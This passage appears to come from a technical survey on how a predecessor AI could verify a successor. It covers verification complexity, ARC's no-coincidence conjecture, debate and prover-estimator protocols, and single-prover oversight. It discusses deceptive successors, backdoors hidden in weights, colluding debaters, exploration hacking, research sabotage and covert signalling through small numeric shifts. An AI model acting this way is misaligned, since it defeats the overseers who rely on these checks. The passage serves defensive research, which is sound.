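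If 0 is the forbidden output, "no input produces it" means that the formula has no solution. Deciding such claims is coNP-complete, and every true one has a short proof only if NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. A single bad input refutes a claim of safety, but no known kind of short proof works for every safe network. An interactive proof could convince a predecessor, but the honest prover might have to count the solutions of enormous formulas.

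Verification tools do better than this suggests on many real networks. Each ReLU neuron either passes its number on or replaces it with 0. Once a tool has fixed which neurons do each, the rest is linear arithmetic, which is easy to check. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the tool can calculate bounds that rule out huge groups of them at once. The record of a finished search is a certificate of safety, though in the worst case it is exponentially long.

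Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. By 2022, the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the claims covered only tiny changes to individual pictures. The size of the input region a claim covers matters at least as much as the size of the network. A claim about every prompt to a language model with trillions of parameters would involve a far larger network and input region than any in these tests.

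Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is still NP-complete when the network's shape is restricted to at most four neurons per layer. If a network repeatedly processes its own output, as a controller might, and the number of rounds has no limit, the problem becomes undecidable.

For transformers, the design behind most language models, even a bad input may be too long to serve as a certificate. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study an idealised version that reads texts of any length and accepts or rejects them. Deciding whether it accepts any text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. For some of these transformers, the shortest accepted text is doubly exponential in the network's size, so nobody could write it down. Because EXPSPACE is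 provably larger than PSPACE, an interactive proof with one prover can't settle the question in general. Real models limit the length of their input, which removes this extreme case.

All of these are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges. They leave open that the networks people actually want to certify are easier.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to state exactly why they might be easier. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, for example, we would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always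 give different outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and a certificate π, such that:

- whenever P(C) is true, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

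With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P therefore almost certainly has it for a reason, as the circuit that flips every bit does. The conjecture is that a short certificate can always show the reason.

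Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers also think is false. The remaining 1% lets V accept some circuits that lack the property but look as if they might have it. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of satisfying P by luck. V must accept every such circuit that satisfies P, but it may be unable to distinguish these from the ones that don't, so it may have to accept both.

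Under the conjecture, completeness holds for every circuit, but soundness holds for only 99% of random ones. This is a serious weakness for a predecessor checking its successor, because a deceptive successor is not a random circuit, and whoever designed it could aim for the 1% where soundness can fail. Even if the conjecture is true, it supports premise 3 but does not prove premise 4.

The evidence in its favour is mostly intuition and history. Christiano argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computational experiment, at least approximately. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of ARC's researchers reports that in experiments on small circuits, the ones that satisfied P had very obvious structure. It is unclear whether this holds for larger circuits.

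Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the same discussion. One commenter argued that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them, and that mathematicians overlook this because they study unusually tidy questions. ARC replied that an event with a 1% chance needs no explanation if it had many opportunities to happen. Property P, by contrast, is so improbable that it should not occur by luck in any circuit of reasonable size. This answers the examples of ordinary accidents, such as a program that happens to stop after 100 steps, but it doesn't show that every reason fits into a short certificate.

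The conjecture remains open. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute lists a proof of it among the problems it wants researchers to work on. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), uses an extra assumption to derive stronger versions from it. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the conjecture closer to AI by replacing the circuits with random neural networks. They show that suitably wide and deep networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function their neurons apply is nonlinear and averages to zero over a bell curve. They do not predict whether the conjecture is true, but they write that its truth would be evidence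 that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and its failure would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common.

ARC's work has moved towards using a network's weights to estimate how often it will do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example. Winer uses the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ to show how this differs from sampling. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose the scores of 1,000 numbers add up to 200. A sampler would estimate an average of 0.2 for all the numbers. ARC's kind of estimator assumes only that +1 and −1 are equally likely for the numbers it hasn't examined, so it divides 200 by 2³⁰ and gets an average very close to zero. If that assumption is wrong, someone has to give the estimator the structural reason why as advice.

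Matolcsi doubted that anyone could say which facts need explaining and which can be assumed. A model has simply learned that "Obama" follows "Barack", and an explanation can assume that. But an explanation that may also assume the model tells the truth will miss deception. The 2026 reply is that ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside the computation and assume only facts about the data, the simpler the better. "This model always behaves nicely" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model. The distinction is clearer than before, but no one has yet applied it to a real network. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice.

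Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Behaviour that someone has hidden

So far the obstacle has been unintended complexity. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a builder can also hide behaviour in a network so well that no efficient examiner could find it in the finished weights.

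Faults can be hidden from a search, but a sound verifier that requires proof of their absence will not accept a system that has them. Such a verifier would not be complete, because at present it would have to reject every capable network, including any without faults.

Another reply is to neutralise hidden behaviour without finding it. Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues developed defences of this kind for tasks in which the right answers follow a simple mathematical rule, at least approximately. They work much like the spot-checks that recover an entry from a slightly faulty table. Suppose a model is supposed to multiply by 7 modulo 101, but gives a false answer for one secret input, 20. A user who wants the answer for 20 picks a random number, say 58, and asks about 58 and 78 (20 + 58) instead. The answers are 2 and 41, and their difference, 39, is the right answer for 20.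 The user can get a wrong result only if one of the two questions is the secret input, which has a chance of 2 in 101, and never learns whether the model had a secret input.

Recovering a correct answer from a system's answers to random other questions requires a known relation between the answers. Multiplication has such a relation, but nobody knows one that would recover an honest research plan from a model's answers to random other requests.

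Christiano and several co-authors studied a more general defence in 2024. If a defender can learn a fresh copy of the model's behaviour from random examples, the copy will almost certainly lack any behaviour that very few inputs trigger. The defender can then compare the two on each new input and distrust the original where they differ. But for a successor, this amounts to training a second successor. AISI lists as a central open question whether people can efficiently defend some natural class of models that they cannot efficiently learn. A positive answer would mean that defending a model can take less computation than training a replacement.

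The remaining reply is to control how the system is built. Winer plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, before there has been a chance to disguise it. A network's history can be much simpler than the finished network. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight of AlphaZero, the game-playing system that DeepMind trained without human examples. All of these fit in a short file, but working out the weights from them means repeating the training. ARC doesn't yet know how to turn such a history into a description that a verifier could use.

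Watching also works only if the builder cannot interfere with the record. With a proof of training, people would still have to judge whether the training program and data were safe, which includes deciding whether to trust the AI models that wrote much of the code.

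## When correctness depends on human judgment: oracles and debate

Whether a contract is fair or a research plan is safe depends partly on how people would judge it. Theorists model that judgment as an oracle, which here means a function that takes a question written as a string of bits and returns one bit, such as 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable".

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. A program can do the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires querying the oracle. All parties query the same oracle, but the verifier has to ask a person, which takes far more effort than predicting from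 training what a person would say, as an AI prover does. A good protocol therefore needs few queries from the verifier.

A result relativises if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The best-known theorems about single provers do not relativise.

### Where the classical proofs break

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier needs a value at a point such as (5, 3, 10), where a human judge cannot provide one.

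One could try to define such an answer with a polynomial that matches the judge's answers. Suppose that questions are two bits long, and that the judge answers 0 to (0, 0) and 1 to the other three. The only matching polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable is x + y − xy, and its value at (5, 3) is −7. If the judge had answered 0 to (1, 1), the polynomial would have been x + y − 2xy, with the value −22. Every answer affects the result, so the verifier would have to ask all four questions to compute it. For questions 100 bits long, it would have to ask 2¹⁰⁰, and it can't take the prover's word for the value instead.

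A cleverer proof would not fix this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two results from 1994 on the point. Richard Chang and several co-authors proved that IP = PSPACE fails for a random oracle, whose answers are set by independent coin flips and then stay fixed. Lance Fortnow described an oracle for which the PCP theorem is false.

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, both working at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), drew a rule of thumb from such results. As Chen and colleagues report it, a result about interactive proofs has to relativise if it is to matter for AI safety. Irving and Marshall also listed what a polynomial-time verifier needs in each case. Making the provers compete restores what the oracle takes away:

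| What the verifier can check | Provers needed without an oracle | Provers needed with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim in PSPACE | One | Two that compete |
| Any claim in NEXP | Two that cannot communicate | Two that compete, where each side can question fresh copies of the other |
| That a program halts | Two that share quantum entanglement | Two that compete and can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

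Irving and Marshall apply the rule only where correctness ultimately depends on something as messy as human judgment. Where a person can write the verifier as a program, as for greatest common divisors, methods that do not relativise work well. They would also welcome a counterexample to the rule, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. Relativising is not enough by itself, because giving everyone the same oracle models the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI's intuition.

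### One lie in a thousand judgments

Suppose a human judge would find each of a contract's 1,000 clauses either acceptable or unacceptable, and a prover claims that the number of acceptable clauses is even. This artificial claim is an extreme case of an answer that depends on every judgment. The prover can make an odd count look even by lying about a single clause. A verifier that asks the judge about 30 randomly chosen clauses has a 3% chance of catching the lie.

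More ingenious questioning can't help much. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove this for the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are coin flips. For any time limit t, some computation takes t steps and forces the verifier in every single-prover protocol to make a number of queries proportional to t. Applied to the contract, their argument runs as follows:

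1. Suppose that a protocol works and that the true count is odd. A cheating prover picks one clause at random and runs the honest prover's program, but reverses the judge's answer about that clause.
2. With that answer reversed, the count is even, so the honest program produces a convincing proof.
3. The verifier can notice only if it asks the judge about the chosen clause. If it asks about q clauses, the chance of this is at most q/1,000.
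4. If the verifier accepts honest proofs with probability at least 2/3, it therefore accepts this false one with probability at least 2/3 − q/1,000. To get that down to 1/3, it has to ask about at least 334 clauses.

Cheating takes hardly more computation than being honest, so it doesn't help to assume that the prover has limited computing power or can't break some cryptographic code. The result also holds for protocols with many rounds of questions. A companion theorem shows that for some claims with t-bit certificates, the prover must send a number of bits proportional to t, even if the verifier can make many more than t queries.

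Human judgments follow patterns. Someone who rejects one unfair clause will probably reject a similar one, and the theorem does not rule out protocols that exploit such patterns. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists three known ways around the theorem. One can add an honest opponent (this is debate), restrict the claims to robust computations, or have the judge sign each answer cryptographically.

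### Two provers and one question

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two provers with opposed claims argue before a weak verifier, and one wins exactly when the other loses. In the contract example, a defender claims that the count is even and a challenger claims that it is odd:

1. The defender states whether the count is even or odd in the first 500 clauses, and the same for the last 500. The verifier checks that the two statements fit the overall claim.
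2. The challenger picks the half it disputes.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half, which shrinks to 250 clauses, then 125, and so on. After ten rounds, one clause is left, and the verifier asks the judge about it.

If the overall claim is false, the defender's statement about at least one half is false. A challenger that knows what the judge thinks can pick a false statement every time, so the last statement is false and the defender loses. If the claim is true, an honest defender makes only true statements and wins whatever the challenger picks. The judge answers one question instead of at least 334.

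The verifier doesn't have to read all ten rounds. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the defender writes out all 999 intermediate results of the count at once, and the challenger points to one that is wrong. The verifier reads ten bits to learn which one, then three more for that result and the two values it came from. In general, the verifier reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation with s steps. If the answer depends on all n inputs, the verifier must read at least log₂(n) bits in any debate, so the minimum here is ten.

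Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate between two provers with a polynomial-time verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE (DEBATE = PSPACE). Without an oracle, one prover can settle the same problems, but the proof for two is much simpler. To find out who wins a Hex position under perfect play, the verifier has one prover play White and the other Black. If both play perfectly, a single game gives the answer. The verifier only has to check the finished board, without evaluating a polynomial as in the one-prover proof. If deciding who won takes human judgment, the verifier can ask a human, so the proof works with any oracle.

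### Debaters with limited computing power

Perfect play can take far more computing power than any AI system has. Doubly efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced, requires the honest side to win with little more work than the original computation takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Let T be the number of steps in the computation, S the memory it uses, and l the length of a question to the judge. Apart from constant factors, the bounds are:

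| Kind of debate | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Questions to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| With cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
| With cross-examination, when the judge's answers vary | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the basic version, the defender states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the computation. The challenger disputes the first or second half, and they repeat the process on the disputed half until one step is left. With cross-examination, a party can question fresh copies of a prover that have not seen the earlier questions. In this version, the defender produces a record of the whole computation, the challenger names a faulty step, and the verifier checks only that step.

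The last row allows for people who answer the same question differently on different days. The defender now states how likely the judge is to say yes at each step. K measures how sensitive the result is to these probabilities. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. The even-or-odd claim is very sensitive. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, a judge who errs on each clause with probability 1 in 1,000 gets the wrong final answer 43% of the time. K is about 1,000 here, so the bound allows around a million questions. The method saves work only when K is well below the square root of T.

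Even with K = 1, the published protocol asks the judge the disputed question about 20 million times to detect an error of 1/600 in a stated probability. Much of that number comes from loose constants in the proof, but any scheme would need tens of thousands of answers to measure a probability that precisely.

The defender also has to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this a significant sacrifice. For a large piece of software, it would mean documentation complete enough to answer every possible criticism in advance.

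### What the challenger has to know and want

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI models with the same abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful. Doubly efficient debate relaxes the requirement of equal abilities, because an honest prover can beat a stronger liar. But the honest prover must still be able to do the computation and predict the judge.

In the contract example, if the defender has lied about one clause and the challenger can't predict the judge, the challenger has to guess which half to dispute. After ten guesses, it reaches the false statement in about one debate in a thousand, which is no better than a verifier that asks about one random clause. Debate saves the judge's time because the challenger already knows the judge's answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably lies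 less in computation than in facts it has learned. If only the defender has learned some fact, the challenger and the judge may both be unable to dispute a lie about it.

Debate also depends on the challenger's goals. Training rewards the challenger for exposing lies, so a system that pursues only reward will expose every lie it can. But two copies of a successor that share a hidden aim could cooperate, with the defender lying and the challenger raising no objection. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' set-up, people judge debates only during training. Once the model is in use, its users trust the defender's answer unless the challenger objects. The guarantee then depends on training having produced a challenger that always objects to a lie. That is a claim about an AI system's goals, which is what the predecessor was trying to certify.

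*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still pursue a hidden aim by choosing which true things to present. In the version of debate with probabilities, the verifier has to tolerate small errors, so a defender can convey information unrelated to the question by shifting each number slightly within that tolerance. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes an extra check for errors that keep leaning the same way, which reduces how much a defender can convey this way but requires more work from the verifier.

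A correct debate establishes what the judge would say, and the judge may be wrong. Random mistakes are manageable if the result is not too sensitive to them. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the defender chooses how to break up the claim and can steer the debate towards a question that people reliably get wrong. AISI lists protection against this as an open problem. An AI judge may be no safer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments in which debate helped human judges but not weaker models.

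### Flaws that neither prover can find

An honest, capable and motivated challenger can still lose. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose a defender claims that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. A challenger can easily refute the second statement by finding the factor 7. If the number is instead the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, the challenger can still run a fast test and know that one of the defender's statements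 is false. But it would have to find a factor to identify which one, and no known algorithm for ordinary computers does that in polynomial time. The defender might not know which statement is false either.

The verifier can't side with a challenger just for saying "there is a mistake somewhere". A dishonest challenger could say the same about a long argument that is correct, and in both cases almost every step the verifier samples will be fine. In the prime-number example, the challenger could point out that listing intervals is a suspicious way to show that a number is prime. In the 2020 debates about physics problems, the challenger had no such clue to point to. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. An expert who had solved many similar problems might sense that an approach was wrong, but would struggle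 to justify that feeling to a judge.

### Making the defender find the error

Prover-estimator debate gives the job of locating errors to the defender:

1. The defender breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The challenger, here called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. The defender picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim.
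4. In the last round, the verifier compares the estimator's probability with the human judge's answer.

The defender earns a reward for correctly saying in which direction the estimator has erred, and the possible reward grows each round. Suppose the defender splits the candidate factors of a huge number into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator knows that exactly one does, but neither player knows which. The estimator can therefore give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true and still consistently judge the overall claim false. The defender will probably pick a true subclaim, and the estimator is then off by only 10 percentage points. If the defender hides the flaw in the same way again, the next error is about 1 point, and the defender earns almost nothing.

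A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a correct argument. If a conclusion needs 1,000 subclaims to be true, the estimator can say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being true. Each probability is nearly right, but if one subclaim is false, the conclusion fails. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the changes are coordinated.

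Suppose 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn it, at least 150 of the 600 must be wrong, or one in four. An estimator that rejects the conclusion must therefore lower its confidence in the supporting studies by an average of 25 percentage points, and an honest defender can win by pointing to one of them. This argument is stable with ρ = 4. For an argument that needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true, or for the even-or-odd claim, ρ is 1,000.

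Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest defender can win if it has a stable argument and can answer the subclaims. If the defender is dishonest, some estimator does well on average over the questions, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore conservative and rejects correct arguments that are too unstable. But the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. AISI suspects that some form of exponential growth is unavoidable.

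An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in terms of how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others, and the proof did not work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

### The 2026 protocol and its limit

Li, Xun and Chen then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). The challenger first checks how sensitive the defender's argument is to errors. Suppose the defender claims that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion. Being wrong about one paper would overturn the majority, so the defender loses as soon as the challenger points this out. If the defender instead claims support from two thirds of the papers, the challenger picks one of those papers at random.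 If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those papers don't really support it, so the challenger has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim.

For other kinds of arguments, the challenger gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Within that constraint, it makes the total weight of all the subclaims as small as possible, then picks one subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. The smallest possible total is ρ, the number in the definition of stability. If the debate goes d levels deep, the challenger exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 293 repetitions, each ending with one question to the judge, expose a false claim at least 99% of the time. If every claim were split into 99 parts, checking everything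 at the bottom level would take 970,299 questions.

The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, so hiding it in an obfuscated argument doesn't help the defender. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each individual question, and the challenger's strategy doesn't depend on the defender's.

Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, then any checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98·ρᵈ answers from the oracle. This count includes the challenger's lookups as well as the verifier's questions. The contract debate needed only one question to the judge because the challenger already knew the other answers. To do better, a protocol would need more than question-and-answer access to human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind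 IP = PSPACE could provide this, because using them would amount to reading the code that implements a person's judgment.

Stable arguments may be rare. AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, if the defender misstates the question at the start, any number of well-supported papers may support the wrong conclusion. Pieces of evidence can also share a hidden source. If 600 studies rely on the same faulty dataset and the judge can't see the fault, sampling more of them won't help.

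### A safety case built on debate

Some AISI researchers have worked out what debate would have to achieve before a company could rely on it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs rests on four claims:

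1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is honest in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids strong moves in training so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a challenger might never use certain good counterarguments. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling this out, such as training the challenger further against a fixed defender to see whether the defender starts to lose, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. The second claim needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and a judge who is reliable enough on the questions that come up. Buhl and colleagues concluded in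 2025 that the sketch could not yet support a strong argument that a system is aligned.

The fourth claim depends on tight restrictions. One copy of the agent answers the developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report before the developers reset everything. Questions that involve value judgments are not allowed. Under these conditions, a few dishonest answers might do little harm. A successor that controlled the next model's training could do more, because one well-placed act of sabotage could affect every later model.

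## Checking one untrusted system without an honest opponent

Debate gives a predecessor little protection if the only opponents are copies of the successor that share its hidden aim. Three papers from 2026 study how to check a single untrusted prover. No such method works for every computation that relies on human judgment, so each paper adds an assumption. In July, Chen and colleagues assumed that a few wrong judgments can't change the result. In October, Ziyi Guan and three co-authors kept that assumption in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* and let the verifier reset the prover. The same month, Chiesa and colleagues had the judge sign every answer.

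### Robust computations

Suppose a program asks a judge a list of questions and combines the answers into one result. The program is ε-robust if the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a result that a few errors could reverse wouldn't mean much.

Suppose the prover claims that the judge would accept more than half of the clauses in the same 1,000-clause contract. If the judge would really accept only 300, the prover has to lie about at least 201 clauses. A verifier that asks the judge about 30 random clauses then has about a 99.9% chance of catching at least one lie. When the claim was that the number of acceptable clauses is even, 30 questions had only a 3% chance of catching the one lie.

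The verifier can't tell in advance whether a few lies could change the result. If the judge would accept 499 clauses, two lies are enough, and 30 questions miss both about 94% of the time. For a simple count, a conservative checker can avoid this problem by requiring proof that at least 600 clauses are acceptable. A prover whose true count is 500 or lower must then lie about at least 100 clauses.

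The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers. In a review of medical studies, the program's first question might be whether a study was randomised. The next question would be about blinding if the answer is yes, and about the control group if it is no. A wrong answer therefore also changes the next question. Chen and colleagues count this as a single error if the answer to the new question is correct.

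### Reading a few entries of a long record

If the program only counts the judge's answers, the verifier could sample them without a prover. A prover becomes useful when the program does more with the answers, such as dropping flawed studies and running a statistical analysis on the rest.

The main tool is an interactive proof of proximity. It lets a verifier test a long document for some property while reading only a few places in it. The verifier may accept a document that nearly has the property, but it almost always rejects one in which more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change. In this case the document is a record of every question to the judge, with its answer. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works like this:

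1. The prover runs the program and keeps the record. It then takes part in a proof of proximity for the claim that the program, given these answers, produces the claimed result. By the end, the verifier has a list of entries it wants to read.
2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the judge and compares the answers.
3. The prover shows, using the layer-by-layer protocol for delegated computation, that the program really would ask these questions in these places.

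Suppose the claimed result is false. By robustness, every record that would produce it differs from the true record in more than a fraction ε of the entries. The true record would therefore almost certainly fail the proof of proximity. The checks in steps 2 and 3 leave the prover almost no way to send anything except entries from the true record, so the prover almost certainly fails too.

Step 3 stops working when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the judge is now needed to work out the questions. Running another proof of proximity for each round of questions doesn't fully fix this. The final result may be robust even though the choice of questions isn't, and one altered answer in the first round might change every question in the second. A cheating system could wait to see which entries the verifier requests before choosing one of many slightly false first-round records.

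Chen and colleagues close the gap by making the prover send a checksum of each round's record at the start. Two different records never share a checksum if both are close to the true one. For yes-or-no answers with at most one lie in a round, the checksum needs only two numbers, the count of yes answers and the sum of their positions in the list. Two records with one lie each differ in at most two places. If their counts match, one has a yes at position i and the other has it at position j instead, so their sums differ by i − j. The checksum therefore commits a cheating prover to one record before the verifier asks about particular entries. Allowing for more lies requires a longer checksum.

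### What the checks cost

In the table, ℓ is the number of questions the program asks, d is the number of rounds they come in, D is the number of layers in the program's circuit, and n is the length of the input. The chance of accepting a false result is 2⁻ᵠ in the top two rows, where q is a number the verifier chooses. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the length of a question and the strength of the cryptography.

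| Setting | Questions to the judge | Verifier's time | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | q/ε | q(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | qd/ε | qd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, with a hash function | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | Polynomial-time provers |

The term εℓD is a weakness. If a program asks a million questions and tolerates 25% wrong answers, εℓ is 250,000, so the verifier does a large part of the work itself. But a program that tolerates 25% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can run the protocol with ε set to 0.1%. That cuts εℓ to 1,000 but multiplies the number of questions to the judge by 250, so the verifier can't minimise both its own computing time and the judge's time.

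The version with a hash function avoids this conflict. The prover hashes the whole record into one short string before the verifier asks for anything. It then gives a succinct argument that it knows a record matching the hash and leading to the claimed result. The verifier asks the judge 2/ε questions chosen at random from the record. With ε = 0.1, that is 20 questions, which miss every lie at most 12% of the time, and repetition reduces the error further. However, the verifier has to assume that the prover can't find collisions in the hash function.

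*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) extends this work to written certificates that need no conversation. It also proves a limit on public verifiers that make no random choices, even for robust computations, because a cheating system can predict exactly which answers such a verifier will look up.

### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The result in the last row of the table does not require robustness. It applies when a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers. For example, suppose an oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and a program queries it on 3, 5 and 7. The polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1 gives these queries at z = 1, 2 and 3. The polynomial F(z) = G(z)² = 4z² + 4z + 1 gives the answers 9, 25 and 49 at the same points.

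The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the program, with these questions and answers, produces the claimed result. The verifier then draws a random number, say 10. The prover reveals that G(10) is 21 and F(10) is 441, or 37 modulo 101, and the verifier asks the oracle for the square of 21. To change even one answer, a cheating prover would have to commit to a different F. In this example the protocol limits F to degree 6, so a false F agrees with the true one at no more than 6 of the 101 points. Real versions use a far larger modulus.

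The verifier needs only one query to the oracle, however many questions the program asks, but the oracle has to answer a question the program never asked. A human judge can't answer such a question, for the same reason that one can't take part in the last step of sum-check. The method fits databases better. Anyone can extend a database of yes-or-no entries to a polynomial, but someone other than the prover has to compute its values at new points. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has yet shown that human judgment has this kind of structure.

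### Resetting the prover

Developers who run a successor on their own hardware can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. The successor then answers the second question without any memory of the first. A rewindable interactive proof uses this ability:

1. The prover runs the program and prepares an encoded record of the whole computation, including the judge's answers. It doesn't send the record.
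2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. Whenever the verifier wants to read one place in the record, it restores that state and asks about that place only.
4. The verifier uses these readings to check that the record describes a valid run with the claimed result. It also picks some of the recorded questions at random and puts them to the judge.

No answer can depend on the verifier's other questions, so the prover is in effect answering from a fixed document. This replaces the hash function and requires no cryptography, so the proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier has to read the program once in advance. After that, its running time grows with the input length, the output length and 1/ε, but barely with the number of questions the program asks.

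Resetting a prover works much like questioning a second prover in a separate room, and the two methods can prove the same claims. But a verifier catches cheating more often with resets, because with two provers it repeats only one question. If a cheating prover answers one question in 100 inconsistently, the verifier with two provers catches it only 1% of the time.

### The digit-recognition experiment

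The number of questions to the judge depends only on ε. If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be false, then t random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The researchers capped this probability at 2⁻⁴¹, or about 1 in 2 trillion. With 31% of the answers wrong, 77 checks are enough, because 0.69⁷⁷ is just below 2⁻⁴¹. With 1% wrong it takes 2,828 checks, and with 0.1% wrong it takes 28,405.

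They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In place of a human judge they used a small classifier that sees only six of an image's nonzero pixels and names the right digit 59.4% of the time. For one image and one candidate digit, the program shows the classifier many random six-pixel views and reports whether more than half of its guesses match the candidate. The results are medians over up to 50 images:

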